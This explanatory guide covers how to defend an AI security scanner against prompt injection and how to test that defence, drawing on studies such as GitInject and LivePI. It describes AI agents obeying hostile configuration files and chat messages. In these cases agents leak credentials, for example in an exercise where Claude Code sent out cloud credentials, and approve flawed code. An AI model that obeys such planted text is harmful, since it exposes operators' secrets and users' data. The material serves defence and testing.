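| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
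| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, arranged to explain the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of rearranging it is less certain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% credible interval ranged from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several steps in sequence, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

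Suppose the kettle shop's scanner needs approval to send its report to an outside developer. In the design Hossain and colleagues recommend, the screen would show the reviewer the operator's rule that no customer data may leave the company, the file name, the recipient, and a statement that the report includes a screenshot of a page with three customers' addresses. The reviewer could open the log entries behind that statement, and the screen would mark any gap in the record. The program that records the scan, not the model, should supply all of this information. If the file or recipient changes after approval, the program has to request approval again.

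Even the best of the four screens let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Human approval should therefore supplement the program's rules, and a reviewer shouldn't be able to override the ban on publishing secrets with one click.

Attackers can also deceive people directly. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like a routine request from a colleague. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the leak, because the instruction came from the user.

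### Responding to a leak

If a secret gets out, the operator should first stop the scan, along with any others that share its credentials or notes. Automatic re-runs of its findings must also stop.

The next step is to revoke the secret, without waiting to find out who planted the text. The kettle shop would ask the delivery company to cancel the key and issue another. It should also end the scanner's login sessions and replace any credentials the scanner could have read, since the key may not be the only secret that leaked. This is easier if the scanner has its own credentials. Cowork's virtual machine, for example, has a token that Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login.

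Revoking the key doesn't undo anything the attacker has already done with it. The shop should ask the delivery company for a record of the key's use between the leak and the moment it was revoked. If customers' details leaked, there is nothing to revoke, and the shop may have to notify those customers.

The operator should save the evidence before cleaning up, because the machine that ran the scan may be temporary and the attacker may delete the planted text. The shop needs the scanner's requests and responses, the network logs, the planted review and details of the account that posted it. After making a private copy, the shop can remove the leaked key from the public page.

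That evidence is still dangerous, because it contains secrets and text that may steer another model. When Anthropic's staff used an internal Slack channel to discuss the malicious prompt from their exercise, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a canary to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up. The kettle shop should keep the planted review out of any ticket or chat that an agent reads, even if that agent is helping with the investigation.

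Finally, the operator should check earlier scans. Searching old reports, comments and build logs for the key will find plain copies but may miss altered or split ones, so the operator should also look for sessions that read a private page and then wrote to a public place. Any past finding whose proof used a live credential should be reviewed again, even if it was marked as confirmed and fixed. Scans should resume only after the operator has closed the route through which the key leaked.

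## Testing the controls together

Most of the evidence concerns one control at a time, but a company that runs a scanner will use several. Two controls can leave the same gap open, or together block so much that the scanner finds nothing. The company therefore has to test its controls together, using attacks to see what leaks and ordinary tasks to see what the scanner can still do.

The best measured example comes from *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for attacking AI agents in live GitHub workflows.

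### Live attacks on GitHub workflows

The researchers attacked only targets they owned. For each run, GitInject creates a public repository, installs a workflow, opens a pull request or issue that contains the attack, and waits for GitHub to run the agent. It then checks what happened and deletes the repository.

They tested five workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They used the vendors' published settings, except that they switched Google's workflow to the riskier trigger, because GitHub otherwise withholds secrets from jobs started by outsiders' pull requests.

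The researchers tested eleven named attacks. Some were meant to make the agent publish a credential or a list of private repositories. Others were meant to make a code reviewer overlook a flaw, or to run up the owner's bill for the model. Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow tested, 15 worked with at least one model. The researchers ran each attack five times on each model they tested it against, and the five results always agreed. Every vendor's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

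These workflows were fully automatic. According to *We cannot simulate AI security research*, a post by GitInject's developers, most workflows don't start automatically for people who aren't collaborators on the project, and almost nobody changes that. The study therefore shows what can happen when a project lets an agent handle strangers' contributions unsupervised, but it gives little indication of how many projects are exposed.

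### Why configuration files worked better

Coding agents look in a repository for a configuration file, where the project's owner can explain its conventions. The agent's software loads this file before the agent reads the pull request, and treats it as instructions from the operator. But the workflow gives the agent the pull request's version of the code, so an outsider can add a configuration file to a pull request and give the agent instructions with the owner's authority before anyone has accepted the change.

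The description of a pull request reaches the model with less authority than a configuration file. Isbarov and colleagues measured the difference by putting the same request in each. Seven of the nine models followed at least one hostile configuration file, which gave 14 comparisons. In ten of these, the request failed when it was in the description, and in the other four it worked there too. For example, a request for Google's API key succeeded in all five runs on each of three Gemini models when it was in the file, and failed in all five when it was in the description.

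Two of the newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted these requests in both the descriptions and the configuration files. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 refused requests in the descriptions but followed those in the files. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, did the same, so an operator can't count on an upgrade to fix the problem. The study tested each model against only two kinds of configuration-file attack and didn't include later models such as Claude Opus 5.

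The attack that runs up the owner's bill did work on Opus 4.7. It requires the agent to keep working at great length, which is much closer to the agent's job than publishing a token. It's also much less harmful, so the model had less reason to refuse.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) found a similar difference between routes in a live test, which attacked an agent on a real server using email, chat and wallet accounts that the researchers controlled. Attacks by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks by group chat succeeded in all 15 cases on all five models. The researchers inspected the software and found that it tagged messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user.

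The kettle shop faces the equivalent risk from a file of testing notes kept with the source code. If the scanner loads those notes as instructions, it should load only a version the owner has approved.

### What each control stopped

Isbarov and colleagues tested their countermeasures against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agents five benign reviewing tasks, such as spotting a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation.

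| Control | Attacks that still worked | Benign tasks completed | What got through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Everything |
| Don't store the repository token with the code | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Four manipulated reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the inflated bill |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Four manipulated reviews, the inflated bill |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | A token theft and a manipulated review through the description, the inflated bill |
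| Review only trusted contributors' pull requests | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Nothing |
| Stop the agent from merging changes | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Everything, although the agent could no longer merge code |
| Inexpensive combination: the first three controls | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | A manipulated review through the description, the inflated bill |
| Full combination: the same three, for trusted contributors only | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | Nothing |

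The first control is a one-line change that had no negative effects in this test, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository, with or without an AI agent. However, it protects only the repository token. It has no effect on the Gemini key, which was in another process's memory.

Restricting the tools stopped all four credential thefts, because each needed the agent to run a command. For an operator worried mainly about leaks, this is the most useful single control that still lets strangers contribute. But the researchers warn that other ways of reading a key may remain. In Microsoft's test, the agent read the key with a file tool, without running a command.

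None of this helps with the manipulated reviews. In one, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw and a configuration file containing the claim that a separate team reviewed such code. Claude did not flag the flaw, though it had when the file was absent. The controls had nothing to block because the agent took no forbidden action.

All the tested configuration files used Markdown, a simple text format. Removing Markdown files stops that attack, but it also hides legitimate documentation and would miss configuration in other formats. Google's agent, for instance, also loads custom commands from another type of file, which the researchers didn't test.

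Two attacks survived the combination of controls without the trusted list, but neither publishes a secret. Stopping them required refusing automatic review to anyone outside the list. All nine attacks come from outsiders, so the agent never reads them. The list alone also stopped all nine, and the agent completed one more benign task with it than with the full combination. In this set of attacks, the other three controls added no measurable protection once the list was in place, though they could still matter if an attacker took over a trusted account. The list also doesn't protect against a hostile configuration file that someone merged before the owner introduced the list.

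How many tasks the list rules out depends on the project. A project that gets most of its code from strangers would lose most of its automatic reviews, not just one task in five. A web scanner could similarly refuse to read anything customers had written, but its operator would then have to test the customer review pages some other way.

The study's results can't show how much disguising a leak as a security finding would have improved an attacker's chances, because none of its attacks presented a secret as proof of a vulnerability and no two attacks differed only in the reason they gave. Some attacks did use other pretexts. An issue disguised as a credential audit failed against all seven models that received it, while a made-up audit notice in a pull request led three models to approve flawed code.

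### Live and simulated tests

Testing an agent in a simulation, where a program makes up the results of the agent's commands, takes far fewer resources than live testing. Isbarov and colleagues compared the two by adapting ten attack tasks to three simulators. They had live results to compare against for 69 combinations of attack task, model and user request, and the attack had succeeded live in 14 of them. AgentDojo missed ten of those 14 successful attacks, and the other two simulators, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, missed all 14.

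The researchers chose six of the ten tasks because they depended on things that exist only on a real GitHub runner, such as a stored token. The simulators had no such token, so they were bound to miss those attacks. The 71.4% is AgentDojo's error rate on this set of tasks, not its general error rate, but it shows how a simulation can make a vulnerable workflow look safe.

A simulation can also raise false alarms. A language model proposed an attack in which text planted in a build log would make a repair agent attach a release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but when the researchers repeated it from an outsider's account, GitHub never started the workflow. A simulation would likely omit that restriction, and a live test run only from the owner's account would not have revealed it either.

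Even a simulation of the model can be badly wrong. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) compared a simulated security analyst with a real model, GPT-4o mini. The simulation predicted that blunt orders hidden in logs would work 92% of the time when there was no defence, but they never worked on the real model. The simulation was based on earlier research, in which such orders were strong attacks.

Results don't always carry over between live systems either. Zhao and colleagues combined a filter on incoming text with fixed rules for each tool call. None of their 169 attacks succeeded on an agent using GPT-5.3-Codex, and the defence interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. But they had written seven of the rules to protect what their own attacks targeted, and they didn't repeat the runs.

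*INFUSE* (2026) got much worse results with Progent, the tool-restriction system that held up well in *AutoDojo*. Progent did not clearly reduce successful attacks, and it cut the agent's useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where this was measured. The agent in *INFUSE* wrote free-form commands instead of calling separate tools, so the researchers had to adapt Progent's rules to it. A company that buys a control with good published results still needs to test it on its own scanner.

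### A test for the shop's own scanner

The kettle shop can run such a test on an isolated copy of its site, with invented customers and dummy payment and email services. The copy should be able to reach the language model's provider but nothing else on the internet. The test should use the same scanner, model, prompt, account permissions, gateway and output filter as a real scan.

Every secret on the copy should be a canary. If the operator uses a new value in each hiding place and for each run, they can trace a leaked value to its page and to the scan that leaked it.

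The tester should post the planted text through the shop's ordinary forms, from an ordinary customer's account. Writing it straight into the database would skip any moderation a real attacker has to get past, and using a privileged account could produce a false alarm like the one with the release label.

Before any attacks, the operator needs to know how useful the scanner is. They could put ten known flaws on the copy, then count how many the scanner finds with the controls off and with them on. The invented reviews should include harmless remarks about security, such as a complaint about a broken login page, because those are likely to cause false alarms.

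The operator should also count the flaws the scanner finds during an attack. In tests of *AgentVisor* (2026), a defence that normally removes an injected request and lets the agent continue, agents completed 66.67% of their tasks under indirect attack, but only 13.33% when the defence just blocked the suspicious step. A scanner that stops at the first suspicious request is safer, but a single planted review could then prevent it from testing the rest of the shop.

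The planted requests should all look like part of the scanner's job. They can differ in the weakness they claim, the page they appear on, the canary they target and the destination they give for it. Changing only the wording may reveal little. When Isbarov and colleagues reworded two attacks ten times each, every version had the same result as the original. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), new attacks that varied the context and the aim succeeded 25% of the time on a Llama model, compared with 5% for the original set, and 45% of the time on GPT-4o mini, compared with 0%. The two sets also differed in their tasks and criteria for success, so the variety may not explain the whole increase.

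Some tests should pair two otherwise identical requests to post a canary, one with no explanation and one that presents the post as proof of a weakness. Comparing the scanner's responses would measure the effect of the disguise.

The first attack scans should run with every control off. If nothing leaks, the planted requests are too weak for this model, and a clean result with the controls on would show little. The operator then repeats the scans with every control on, and again with one control removed at a time. When the researchers removed one of AgentVisor's checks, direct injections succeeded 38.95% of the time. Removing another raised the success rate of indirect injections to 13.33%. If removing a control changes nothing, another control may be blocking the same attacks, as the trusted list did in GitInject, or perhaps none of the attacks reached the control that was removed.

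### Judging the result by the canary

A run counts as a leak if the canary appears anywhere an outsider could read it. Testers can't rely on the scanner's report to decide this, because the scanner may describe the leak as a confirmed vulnerability.

A second model may make the same mistake. *MetaPI* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, uses a model to judge each run and instructs it not to count an action as a successful attack if the action matches the legitimate task. That is sensible when the attacker wants something unrelated to the task, but a judge with the same instructions could mistake a leak disguised as a finding for ordinary work. GitInject mostly avoids this problem by checking the repository, for example for a token in a comment. It uses a model as the judge only where the attack leaves no such trace, and the researchers checked those verdicts by hand.

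For the kettle shop, a program can search for each canary in the public pages, the build logs, the report and the record of outgoing requests. It might miss a canary that the scanner altered or split up. But nobody else is posting on the isolated copy, so the tester can list all the public text the scanner created and look for anything unexplained.

The record should also show how far each attack got. *MetaPI* separately counts attacks that never reached the agent, and a scan likewise shouldn't count as clean if the scanner never opened the planted review. If the scanner read the review and ignored it, the model resisted the attack and the output filter had nothing to block. If the scanner tried to post the canary and the gateway stopped it, the gateway worked. An operator who records only "no leak" can't tell these cases apart and won't know which result might change with the next model.

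After each run, the operator should restore the copy and clear the scanner's notes. Otherwise, something left over from one scan could affect the next.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the scanner leaks the canary in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no leaks in n runs is:

P(no leaks) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Five runs without a leak are weak evidence that a scanner doesn't leak. The 95% Wilson interval, which Isbarov and colleagues use, has an upper limit of 43.4% for the true leak rate when there are zero leaks in five runs. A scanner that leaked that often would still complete five runs without a leak about 6% of the time.

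To put the rate below 5% with 95% confidence, the operator needs enough runs that a scanner with a 5% leak rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

That means 59 runs without a single leak. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, gives the general formula in a report on testing nuclear weapons, where engineers also have to draw conclusions from a small number of tests with no failures. The same calculation gives these figures:

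| To show that the leak rate is below | Clean runs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The Wilson interval would require slightly more clean runs, 73 for the 5% target, partly because it has both an upper and a lower limit. Either method is fine if the operator chooses it before seeing the results. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that manage computer networks, is an example of a larger test. Its best defence allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios, which puts the Wilson upper limit at 1.58%.

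If a leak occurs, the operator should find the cause, fix it and restart the count from zero. Otherwise the total would mix results from two systems, one before the fix and one after.

A live GitInject run typically takes one or two minutes, so 59 of them would take an hour or two. At 16 hours each, 59 full website scans run one after another would take more than five weeks. The shop could use a copy with only a few pages, or run several copies at once. It could keep a few full-length scans to check that the shorter ones are realistic.

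The runs also have to be independent, and 59 scans of the same planted review mostly show how the scanner responds to that review. GitInject's repeated runs on GitHub never gave different results, so four of the five added little. Trying 59 different requests once each would show more about the range of attacks the scanner can withstand, but the 5% figure would still apply only to the kind of requests the tester wrote. None of GitInject's nine attacks succeeded against its full combination of controls, but even if they were a random sample of all possible attacks, which they aren't, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 30%.

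### Attackers who keep trying

A real attacker looks for the request most likely to work instead of picking one at random, and the adaptive attack studies found that attackers can often turn a failed attempt into a successful one. The operator's 59 clean runs may not include anything like the request such an attacker ends up using.

Repeated attempts help an attacker even if the attacker learns nothing from them, as they do against a detector. A scanner that leaked in 1% of runs would pass the 59-run test more than half the time, but an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one leak. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) points out that this kind of calculation doesn't apply to a fixed rule, because the rule blocks the same text every time.

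Attackers may never run out of ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public competition in which successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of slowing. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that tests of agent hijacking be adaptive and measure success over multiple attempts.

The operator should therefore add a second round in which, after each attempt, a skilled tester sees what the scanner did and revises the request. These attempts aren't independent, so their results don't belong in the count of 59. The operator should instead report how many attempts the tester had, what they could see, and whether they ever got a canary out.

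In another part of the test, a short script can take the model's place, so the tester doesn't have to persuade the model to leak anything. The script tries to send a canary through every listed way out of the scanner, unchanged, altered and in pieces. If the gateway and the output filter block every attempt, the operator knows how they behave when an attacker fully controls the model. A fixed rule produces the same result each time, so a few attempts of each kind are enough to test it. The script can't find a way out that nobody listed, which is one reason to let the model and the tester look for one too.

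### When to repeat the test

A result applies only to the system that produced it. *MetaPI* stores each result under a code calculated from the attack, the defence, the models, the system prompt, the limit on the agent's steps and a few other settings, so changing any of them creates a new entry. The kettle shop can keep a similar record, adding the scanner's version, the permissions of its accounts and the places it may contact. *GitInject* would also include failed attempts and what stopped them.

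If the model, its prompt or its tools change, the operator should repeat the full series. A new page, permitted destination or filter rule may need only the script and a few scans aimed at the change. The script is quick enough to run before every real scan.

Some changes happen without the operator doing anything. Isbarov and colleagues warn that their results may already be out of date because vendors may have fixed the flaws they reported. New features can also create new routes for attack. During the study, the set of repository files that could instruct an agent grew from Markdown files to include custom commands and tools. The shop should therefore also repeat the full test on a regular schedule and whenever someone publishes an attack on a similar scanner.
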